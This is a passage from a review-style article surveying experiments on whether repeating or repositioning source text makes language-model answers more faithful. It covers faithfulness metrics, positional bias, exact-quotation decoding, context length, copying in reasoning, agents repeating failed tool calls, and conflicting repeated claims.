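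Deletion did best partly because it kept only 64 percent of the text, which left less to judge. Replacing a claim with source text could also produce a faithful but useless answer. In one case, software replaced an unsupported description of a restaurant's ambiance with a complaint about its menu.

Checkers can also have position bias. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared automatic checkers with human labels on eight sets of summaries. The best checker, based on GPT-4o, averaged 64.1 percent on a measure where guessing would score 50. Reordering the source documents changed its score by as much as 7.8 points, even though the summaries were the same. An experiment on repetition should therefore give the checker the same version of the source every time, because a second copy might change the score even if the answers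 stayed the same.

### High scores without a source

A faithfulness metric can also give high scores to answers written without a source. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 250 biomedical questions. Its answers scored 0.978 for faithfulness when it had no documents, compared with 0.893 to 0.902 when it had retrieved documents, depending on the search method.

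The metric, from the DeepEval evaluation package, checked for claims that contradicted the supplied text, so answers written without any text had nothing to contradict. In the museum example, a model that never received the notice could invent a closing time and still get full marks. If the metric had required the supplied text to support each claim, every factual claim in the answers without documents would have failed.

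The problem was visible in a second score, relevance to the question, which was only 0.287 without documents, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 with them. Bal and Puhan conclude that a faithfulness score is unreliable unless reported with other measures. They used GPT-4o mini to both write and judge the answers, so the judge may have favored its own style of answer.

Very high scores leave little room to detect an improvement. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports average faithfulness above 0.96 for all six versions of a RAG system, with GPT-5.1 both writing and judging the answers. Repetition could raise these averages by less than 0.04. A useful experiment would need harder documents or a stricter judge.

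### Experiments that repeat part of a source

Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, came closest to testing repetition on written summaries. They asked six models to summarise the abstracts of eight papers on yeast. Some prompts repeated one or two key sentences after the abstract. Software chose these sentences for their similarity to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion". Other prompts repeated one or two sentences picked at random from those remaining.

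The table gives the average of six measures of how much wording or meaning each summary shares with the abstract. A higher average means a closer match.

| Sentences repeated | Key sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| One | 0.594 | 0.646 |
| Two | 0.632 | 0.680 |

Repetition brought the summaries closer to the abstracts in wording, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness. If an abstract reports a yield of 15 percent and the summary changes it to 50, nearly all the words still match. A summary that copies more of the abstract also scores higher than a shorter one, even if the shorter one has no errors.

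The advantage of random sentences is hard to explain if repetition works by drawing attention to what is repeated. Summaries written after two random sentences overlapped more with the two key sentences (0.502) than summaries written after the key sentences did (0.411). The extra text may have led the models to write longer summaries or copy more.

Ross and colleagues asked about fictional events, which the models couldn't know from training, so their experiment is better evidence about grounding, although it scored correctness. They gave models between one and five copies of the same document and found almost no significant change. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, gained about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 with two or three copies, and a three-billion-parameter model lost about the same amount with five.

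That test included no other text for the extra copies of the document to outweigh. The result counts against the idea that a second copy generally makes a model read more closely, but it doesn't rule out a benefit when the right passage appears among distractors.

In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that repeated whole sets of documents, repeated one sentence at a time, directly after the original. They tested seven open models on medical exam questions, fact-checking, and questions on subjects such as law and history. On the medical questions, repetition changed 2.0 percent of Gemma-3-27B's answers from wrong to right and 1.3 percent from right to wrong. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 53.6 to 43.2 percent correct, but inserting blank spaces instead also lowered the score, to 46.3 percent.

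The team tested whether repetition moved models toward the right answer or merely disturbed them. For each insertion, they measured how much it changed the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. They then randomized the direction of every change 1,000 times while keeping its size. Repetition corrected more answers than these random changes, without making more right answers wrong, in only 4 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and inserting blank spaces did the same in 4.

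Yu and colleagues chose questions whose answers the passage doesn't state, so their experiment measures reasoning from a passage more than faithfulness to it. But gains and losses could cancel out in the same way in a test of whether the passage supports a model's claims. Given a second copy, the model might drop some unsupported claims and add others, so researchers would need to count both.

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that repeating an assertion in the context sometimes changed a model's answer and sometimes didn't, and that the effect could level off with more copies. This shows that repetition can influence an answer, but not whether the source supports the rest of that answer.

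### Where the source stands in a long summary

The tests of position come closer to measuring whether the source supports the summary. Wan and colleagues scored summaries with MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents. They used it to compare each summary sentence with every document separately, then matched the sentence to the document that supported it best.

This step keeps the score from mixing faithfulness with coverage. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each fully supported by a different one of five documents. Checking the whole summary against each document would make it look only 20 percent faithful to each, although it contains no errors.

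Across several models and datasets, summary sentences about the first and last documents usually had better support than those about documents in the middle. But the middle of a scientific article may be harder to summarize than its introduction or conclusion, wherever it appears in the input. To test the effect of position more directly, the researchers had GPT-4o summarize the same documents with the most important ones placed first, in the middle or last. The table gives faithfulness scores out of 100.

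| Dataset | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle, but their figures only partly support this. Of the three new arrangements, the middle one scored lowest on MultiNews and MultiXScience but highest on ArXiv and PubMed, where the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

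The largest effect was on SummHay, which has 100 documents and about 88,000 words per input. Placing the important documents last raised the score by 21.9 points compared with placing them first. This suggests that repeating an important source near the end of a very long input could make a summary more faithful. However, the experiment moved the documents without copying them, and it used a model from 2024.

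The team also tried giving the model the documents in different orders, having it summarize each version, and merging the summaries. This is a form of re-presentation, but the final step used only the model's own summaries, so it couldn't correct their errors against the source. The more elaborate methods, including this one and merging separate summaries of each document, scored below an ordinary single prompt. Telling the model to focus on the first or last documents improved faithfulness to those documents, but telling it to focus on the middle ones worked less reliably.

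### Missed facts and invented facts

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured separately whether models missed facts in the source and whether they invented facts. They inserted made-up facts about fictional characters into text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* so that models couldn't know the answers from training. Each test had 30 questions. Some asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some asked about something the text never mentions.

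They varied the length of the text and the position of the facts, and tested two prompts. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that follows from the text. The second also told the model to reply "Not mentioned" if the text held no answer, and ended with "Don't make it up". The table gives the percentage of correct responses under the standard prompt, then under the second.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Facts not in the text |
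|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

The instruction reduced fabrication by GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 and hardly affected the other two models. However, GPT-5 mini also refused more questions that it could have answered. When its 272,000-token context window was full, its score fell from 89 to 72 percent on stated facts and from 88 to 68 percent on inferences, but rose from 73 to 90 percent on absent facts.

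A model that refused every question would get a perfect score in the last column. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this effect faithfulness masking, and readers can detect it by checking the first two columns. GPT-5 mini made up fewer answers mostly at the lengths and positions where it had stopped finding facts that were present.

Position affected the models very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found nearly all the stated facts wherever these appeared, but Claude Haiku 4.5's score for inferences dropped to about 50 percent when the facts were in the middle.

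In another test with a full context window, the researchers scattered ten facts through the text in nine different patterns. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered tightly around the middle. But each pattern was tested only once per prompt, and the ten questions in each test weren't independent because they were about the same text.

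Each fact appeared only once, so these results can't show what a second copy would do. Testing one could help explain the refusals. If GPT-5 mini refuses because it can't find the passage, repeating the passage next to the question should restore correct answers without adding fabricated ones. If the instruction has made the model too cautious, repetition may do little.

### Quotations that are not in the source

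Asking a model to quote its evidence gives readers something they can check, but the model may misquote. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to answer questions from documents and put brackets around any words copied from the documents. The researchers then checked whether each bracketed passage appeared word for word in the source. The last column is for a method that restricts what the model can write inside the brackets.

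| Model | Exact quotations, average | Exact quotations, worst dataset | Restricted method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.6% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9% | 37.1% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1% | 62.4% | 100.0% |

Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-4B did worst on a medical dataset that calls for free-form answers. A quotation fails even if the model only changes the tense of a verb, so some failures aren't invented facts. But a reader who relies on exact wording, such as a mechanic following an aircraft manual, can't tell from the brackets which changes are harmless.

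The restricted method limits which tokens the model can choose as it writes. Between an opening and a closing bracket, software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the source and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the source contains "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "August", the next token can be "2" but not "1955". The few remaining failures seem to occur when a single token combines the opening bracket with the next character, so the software doesn't detect the bracket.

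Exact quotation didn't necessarily produce better answers. The share of quoted passages that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 24.1 to 28.4 percent for Mistral-Nemo and from 20.1 to 21.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 32.8 to 32.6 percent for Qwen3-4B. A model can quote the wrong passage word for word, and it can still add unsupported claims outside the brackets.

Signé and colleagues tested quotations inside answers, not passages recited before answering. Misquotation could do more damage in recitation, because the model may then use its altered version as the source. Software can catch such errors with little computation by searching the source for the quoted words before the model continues.

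*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that answers copying more of their context contained fewer unsupported statements. This could be partly because copied text is supported by definition, or because some questions are easier to answer by copying. The study also used prompts to produce answers that copied heavily, and trained a model to prefer them. Training on only 365 examples improved results on the FaithEval test set by 12.2 to 24.5 percent.

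Its analysis attributes the improvement to lower confidence in what the model had learned earlier, rather than to better representations of the context. If this is right, training a model to copy helps in a different way from repeating the input, which lets the model re-encode it.

### Giving a source more weight without repeating it

Some methods supply the source only once but try to make the model rely on it more. An early example, *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), presented the source as a statement by someone called Bob and asked what was true "in Bob's opinion". A model can often answer a factual question from memory, but its memory is less useful for a question about what Bob thinks.

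They tested this on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, using only questions that the model could answer correctly without a passage. In each passage, they replaced the true answer with a false one. They then measured the memorization ratio, which is the number of answers from memory divided by the number from either memory or the passage. A fully faithful model would score zero.

| Prompt | Memorization ratio |
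|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 35.2% |
| "Based on the given text" added | 16.6% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to use the text | 9.1% |
| The same, with examples of following false passages | 3.0% |

Changing a few words cut the answers given from memory by about three quarters, and the examples removed most of the rest. But with the ordinary question, adding examples whose passages were true raised the ratio to 53.3 percent, perhaps because they gave the model no reason to prefer the text over its memory.

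Models released after text-davinci-003 still differed greatly in how far they followed a source that contradicted their training. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models on true and altered versions of the same kind of passage. OpenAI's o1 answered 89.7 percent of questions correctly from true passages and 57.9 percent from altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 72.2 to 36.0 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 80.7 to 74.3 percent. A test that used only true passages would have ranked o1 first, although DeepSeek-R1 was more faithful to what it read.

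Context-aware decoding, which Si and colleagues credit to Shi and colleagues (2024), changes how a model chooses each word. It computes the probability of every possible next word twice, with and without the source, and favors words that the source made more likely:

score(word) = (1 + α) · log P(word | source, question) − α · log P(word | question)

Both probabilities also depend on the answer written so far. α controls how strong the adjustment is, and when it is zero the model behaves normally. Converting the scores back into probabilities that add up to one gives the adjusted choice.

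Suppose a document names Musk as a company's chief executive, but the model learned in training that it was Dorsey. For simplicity, assume these are the only two possible words and α is 1.

| Word | Without the document | With the document | After context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Dorsey | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For "Musk", the calculation is 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.6, and for "Dorsey" it is 0.60² / 0.90 = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20. The document had multiplied the odds of "Musk" over "Dorsey" by six, from 1:9 to 2:3, and the method multiplies them by six again, to 4:1. With α set to 1, the method counts the document's influence twice. Whether a second copy of the document would have the same effect depends on how the model processes it.

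The method needs access to the model's word probabilities and roughly doubles the computation for each word, since the model has to run with and without the source. It also does little to stop the model from adding claims about subjects the source doesn't mention. If the museum notice leaves the probability of "children get in free" unchanged, there is no difference to amplify, and the claim stays as likely as before.

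## Experiments in which more text or more copies do harm

A second copy of the context uses more computation and can also make answers worse. It lengthens the input, gives the model more text to sort through, and adds wording that the model may copy instead of answering. These effects usually occur together, so researchers can only separate them by controlling what the extra text contains.

### Longer inputs

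Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer context hurts performance even when a model can find everything it needs. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short problems. In a separate test, they asked the model to write out the facts and the question exactly. At the longest length, Llama-3.1-8B did this without an error for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, yet its accuracy on those questions was 24.2 percent lower than with the short version.

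Essays might distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points even when all the blanks came before the facts and the facts were right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the facts just as far from the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

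| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| GSM8K (math) | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

One example shows how a longer input can make an answer less faithful. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank spaces added to the input, the model restated these facts and worked out that x2 is 100. It then wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

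Larger commercial models were harmed less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that is itself a form of repetition. The model recites the relevant facts from the long input. Software then puts the recited text and the question into a new, short prompt, and the model answers from that prompt alone. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K with essays as filler.

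| Tokens of filler | Direct answer | Recitation first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

Recitation helped by 5.6 points even when there was no filler to remove, so writing out the facts seems to help in itself. But the gain at 26,250 tokens was 31.2 points, and most of that must have come from removing the filler. Replacing a long input with a second copy is therefore very different from adding a copy to it. The method also depends on the model reciting the right passage, since the model can't recover anything it leaves out. GPT-4o gained between 0 and 4 points on two question-answering tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

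*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026; not the lead author of *Lost in the Middle*) disputes the explanation. The main task was to find one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 percent of the time when it could attend to the filler, but only 48 to 54 percent when the filler was masked. Masking evidently does some harm that length does not. Liu attributes this to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbering, which models never encounter in training.

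Blank spaces may also do harm. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1 percent with no filler and 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0 percent with as many tokens of blank space. The two controls that seemed to isolate length therefore look much weaker than they did in 2025. However, length could still do harm when a model has to reason, since finding a code requires no reasoning and Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

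Experiments suggest that extra text harms at least some newer models. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before difficult problems. The table shows the models' accuracy with and without the extract, and how much the extract shortened their reasoning on the math problems.

| Model | Olympiad math | Graduate-level science | Change in reasoning length, math |
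|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 85.1 → 82.1 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 84.1 → 82.6 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 78.3 → 57.6 | −51% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 81.6 → 78.0 | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 89.6 → 89.6 | −14% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five, was barely affected. It solved ten fewer of the 400 math problems, which could be chance. The other four lost accuracy on both tests, though some of the differences are small.

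The models seem to have checked their work less. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning at that point 21 percent of the time with no extra text and 46 percent with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to that point was the same, so the extra text must have caused the difference.

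So the 2025 finding partly holds for 2026 models, although this experiment used irrelevant text and doesn't separate the effect of length from that of distraction. If a second copy of the problem shortened reasoning in the same way, that could be one reason repetition helps so little in reasoning mode, but the experiment didn't test this.

### More text to sort through

In lookup tasks, the content of the extra text matters much more than its length. When Liu replaced the neutral filler with sentences of the same form as the evidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Nearly all the measured harm came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time when no sentence did this, and 25 to 52 percent when at least one did. An exact second copy repeats the original code, so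 these results suggest it should do little harm.

Even a small amount of misleading text can cause most of the drop in a model's performance. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the context length fixed and varied the share of misleading passages, which were on the right topic but lacked the answer. In one setup, the rest of the context was a few short sentences, repeated ("The grass is green. The sky is blue..."). At 128,000 tokens, the first 10 percent of misleading passages caused 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance on Natural Questions, compared with the 10 percent they would have caused if each passage had done equal harm.

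Their explanation uses the same attention weights that determine how much repeated text counts. Leaving out the instructions and the question, the share of attention on the right passage is:

1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b)

Here p is the fraction of the other text that is misleading. The right passage has a weight of 1, and the other text has a total weight of a if it is all harmless and b if it is all misleading. If a is 1 and b is 60, the right passage gets 50 percent of the attention when p is zero, 12.7 percent when p is 10 percent, and 1.6 percent when p is 100 percent. Replacing half the misleading passages in that last context with harmless text would raise the right passage's share to only 3.2 percent.

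The formula also suggests that, with p at 10 percent, a second copy of the right passage would raise its combined share from 12.7 to 22.5 percent. A duplicate of a misleading passage would do the most harm in an otherwise clean context and very little in one already full of such passages.

Tests with duplicated passages have found small effects. *CUE-R* (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B with one retrieved passage given twice, on 60 questions that each need two documents. Depending on where the copy went, correctness either stayed at 0.583 or fell to 0.567, and a score for grounding in the passages either stayed at 0.825 or fell to 0.808. This is one of the few direct measurements of grounding with and without a copy, but 60 questions are too few to detect a change of several points. Ross and colleagues found that paraphrased copies made about as little difference as exact ones. The smallest model gained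 slightly, while the eight-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with two or three versions than with one.

Logic puzzles can test whether a model does less work when part of its input repeats. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave models clauses such as "either Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team" and asked for an arrangement that satisfies every clause. The average share of valid solutions from the four models in the main comparison fell from 85 percent with 50 clauses to 50 percent with 100 clauses.

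The researchers then built 100-clause puzzles by giving the same 50 clauses twice, with new names in the second set. These puzzles were significantly harder for the models than the 50 clauses alone, and did not differ significantly in difficulty from puzzles with 100 distinct clauses (p > 0.1). The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are equally hard, because the data may also be compatible with a sizeable difference. With ten puzzles per setting and four models, each condition had at most 40 independent results. If each result were a pass or fail, with pass rates near 50 percent, the gap would have to be at least about 22 points to be significant. The researchers averaged six wordings of each puzzle, which lowers that threshold somewhat, but they could still have missed an advantage of five or ten points.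 A confidence interval for the difference would have been more informative than the p-value.

The test is also weak evidence about the effects of prompt repetition. Because the second set used new names, the model had twice as many people to place and had to detect that the two halves shared a structure. A word-for-word copy adds no new people and needs no separate solution.

### Too many copies

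*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of repeating single words in 13 open models. Each prompt contained between one and 30 copies of a noun, and Wang measured the probability that the model would produce the noun again. In one version, the model continued directly after the copies. In the other, it continued a new sentence that followed the copies, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

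In the three models tested, the probability directly after the copies rose with the number of copies and then leveled off. After the new sentence, the probability usually peaked at a small number of copies and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.223 with three copies and 0.065 with 30.

Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, but the measure used was almost certain to show one. For each word, it takes the highest probability at any number of copies and subtracts the probability at 30. Since 30 is one of the numbers compared, the result can never be negative. The average curves are better evidence. They fell from an earlier peak in 12 of the 13 models, while SmolLM2-1.7B's was still rising at 30 copies. The 12 peaks came anywhere from one to 20 copies, so no single number of copies is safe for all the models.

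The decline depended on which word was repeated. In four models, the probability of the target was below 0.001 after 30 copies of an unrelated word or a block of random words. The target was therefore still far more likely after 30 copies of the repeated word than after none, though less likely than after a few.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the block of copies received about 11 percent of the attention with three copies and 47 percent with 30. If every copy had kept the same score, the share would have risen to about 55 percent, so the simple formula for added weight comes fairly close. But attention per copy fell from about 3.7 to 1.6 percent, and the probability of the word fell too, so again more total attention did not bring more influence. Wang measured attention for only ten words per model and did not experimentally change it, so these figures can't show why the word's probability fell.

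Repeating single words is a poor test of repeating documents. "The word I keep thinking about is" has no correct answer, and a list of 30 identical nouns contains no facts to get right or wrong. A model might reasonably treat such a list as a finished pattern and continue the new sentence with something else. People also seldom give a model 30 copies of a document. The word-list result doesn't show how many copies of a document would be too many, but it is a reason not to assume that more copies are always better, as is the earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that accuracy on math problems peaked at two or three readings.

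### Copying instead of reasoning

Recitation helps when a model copies the right facts, but models that reason at length often copy much more. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning repeated its prompt word for word. They used arithmetic problems whose facts were scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of other numerical statements. All seven models tested copied more as the context grew. At the longest length, 52.7 percent of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also appeared in the prompt.

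Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. The table gives DeepSeek-V3.2's results at 64,000 tokens, with the number of attempts in parentheses. The last column includes only problems that take ten steps to solve.

| Share of reasoning copied | Correct, all problems | Correct, ten-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 55% (208) | 63% (104) |
| 20–40% | 64% (721) | 69% (372) |
| 40–60% | 11% (105) | 6% (48) |
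| Over 60% | 0% (16) | 0% (4) |

The same collapse appears among problems with equal numbers of steps, which is evidence against the explanation that harder problems cause both more copying and more errors. The model did best when it copied between 20 and 40 percent, so the table doesn't support copying as little as possible. Only about one attempt in nine copied more than 40 percent.

The collapse could still be a symptom of the model's failure to identify which facts it needs, which may lead it to keep transcribing the prompt. In line with this, DeepSeek's correct solutions copied more from the relevant facts and less from the rest than its wrong ones did. Five of six other models showed the same pattern. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely copied much.

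But copying can also cause failure directly, by using up the tokens a model needs for its answer. One model, asked to find the three most frequent words in a long text, copied the text until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens and never answered. Many of the heavy-copying attempts by the two smaller Qwen models also ended this way. In these cases the models gave no answer, which is different from giving one that the source doesn't support.

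Fang and colleagues came closer to testing for a causal effect by changing what models copy. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with different rewards and averaged its scores on four other benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 78.5 |
| Correct answers, plus copying relevant text | 73.4 |
| Correct answers, minus copying irrelevant text | 72.0 |
| All three | 81.3 |

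Training the model not to copy irrelevant text made it worse unless the training also encouraged it to copy relevant text, so the amount copied can't be the whole problem. But training changes much else about a model. A direct test would be to insert a copied passage into otherwise identical reasoning and see whether the answer changes. On present evidence, heavy copying seems mainly to be a sign that the model has failed to pick out the relevant facts, though it also causes failures when it goes on too long.

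### Repeating a mistake because it is in the context

Software agents offer a cleaner test of whether having text in the context makes a model more likely to copy it. An agent is a model that acts by writing calls to tools, such as a calendar or a contact list. When a call fails, the software usually adds both the call and the error message to the context so that the model can correct itself. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that adding them made six small models more likely to repeat the failed call. Given four possible calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

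To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that gave no hint of whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained, and on average the text of the call accounted for 83 percent of the effect. In a separate test on program repair, error messages slightly reduced repetition, so the models could make some use of them, but the failed text had a stronger influence. When the error message is present, the context contains both the failed call and a reliable statement that it failed, so a model that repeats the call is following the wording of its context and disregarding the information in it.

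Extra copies of a failed call could make a model more likely to repeat it. When the error message quoted the call, so that the call appeared twice, SmolLM2-135M became nearly four times as likely to write it again, while the probability for Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly changed. Both models were much more likely to write the call again when the context recorded it failing twice than when it recorded one failure.

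Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. A note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from explaining the error. Gumaan then had one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
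|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stay in the context | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| Software deletes the whole attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Call stays, but software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition because it returned the model to the context in which it had made the mistake. Since the model always chose its most probable next token, it tended to make the same mistake again. The description roughly halved repetition, although this could be chance with so few tasks. The model also solved two fewer tasks with the description than with the standard method, so avoiding an old error evidently doesn't help a weak model find the right call.

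The largest of the six models had only 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM2 was the only family tested at several sizes, and among its three models the effect weakened as size increased. Gumaan warns against extrapolating from this to models many times larger. For small models, it may be better to describe an error than to quote it. The same could apply to a correction that repeats the outdated claim it is meant to replace.

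## Experiments with sources that contradict each other

Repetition is riskier when the context contains a contradiction, because extra copies of one claim can outweigh a correction that appears only once. A second report should count only as far as it adds evidence. Suppose we think the Harbour Museum is equally likely to close at four or at five in January. A visitor reports that it closes at four, and visitors are four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. The odds of a four o'clock closing are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A second visitor who found out independently and reports the same time raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if the second visitor only copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the copy would read the same whether or not the original was right.

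Two reports can look identical whether they are independent or copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule using only the reports and their general accuracy can give the right probability in both cases. To weigh copies properly, a model needs information about where the reports came from, such as source labels.

Many reports are only partly independent. Two newspapers may rely on the same press officer, for example, but each may also make its own mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if it is 1. Ignoring every related report would therefore also be a mistake.

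### Three incompatible answers in one text

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia articles cut to about 5,000 words. In one version, the statements named Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth as the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, so a model had no good reason to choose any of them. Each name appeared once, twice or five times. They also varied the order of the names, their place in the article, and whether the article was on a related subject.

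For eight open models, they compared the probabilities of the three names as the next words of the answer and counted the most probable name as the model's choice. They report the effect of repetition as an odds ratio. A ratio of 3 means that repeating a name triples its odds of being chosen over a name that appears once. If the three names would otherwise be equally likely, a name with an odds ratio of r gets this share of the choices:

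r / (r + 2)

The other two names each keep a weight of 1. Without repetition, every name would get a third.

| Model | Odds ratio, two copies | Odds ratio, five copies | Share with five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.86 | 21.19 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.04 | 5.64 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.48 | 8.00 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.83 | 25.89 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.33 | 7.66 | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 | 12.29 | 86% |
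| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 | 63.05 | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 | 2.34 | 54% |

Five copies raised a name's share from 33 to 54 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and to 97 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. For several models, copies after the second added little. If copies had equal attention scores and influence were proportional to attention, five copies would multiply the name's odds by 5. The increase was larger in seven of the eight models.

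The shares are only a rough guide, because the effect of repetition depended on the arrangement. The odds ratios in the table apply when the repeated name comes first, all the statements are together at the start, and the article is unrelated. With a related article, the ratio for five copies roughly doubles for Llama-3.3-70B, which raises the share to 71 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio falls by more than half, but the share is still 93 percent.

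Whether the largest model was the least affected depends on how the effect is measured. When the models wrote out their answers, Llama-3.3-70B's odds ratio for five copies was 138.5, which corresponds to a share of 99 percent. That analysis included only answers that gave a single name, about 69 percent of the model's total. Two small commercial models, tested only on written answers, also favored repeated names. With five copies, the odds ratio was 28.4 for GPT-4o mini and 10.0 for GPT-4.1 nano.

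The researchers ran the test again on some of the models, using other invented names and real countries as rival winners of the Eurovision Song Contest. Repetition still had a strong effect, so the effect wasn't limited to Xaltruvia.

### How often models report the conflict

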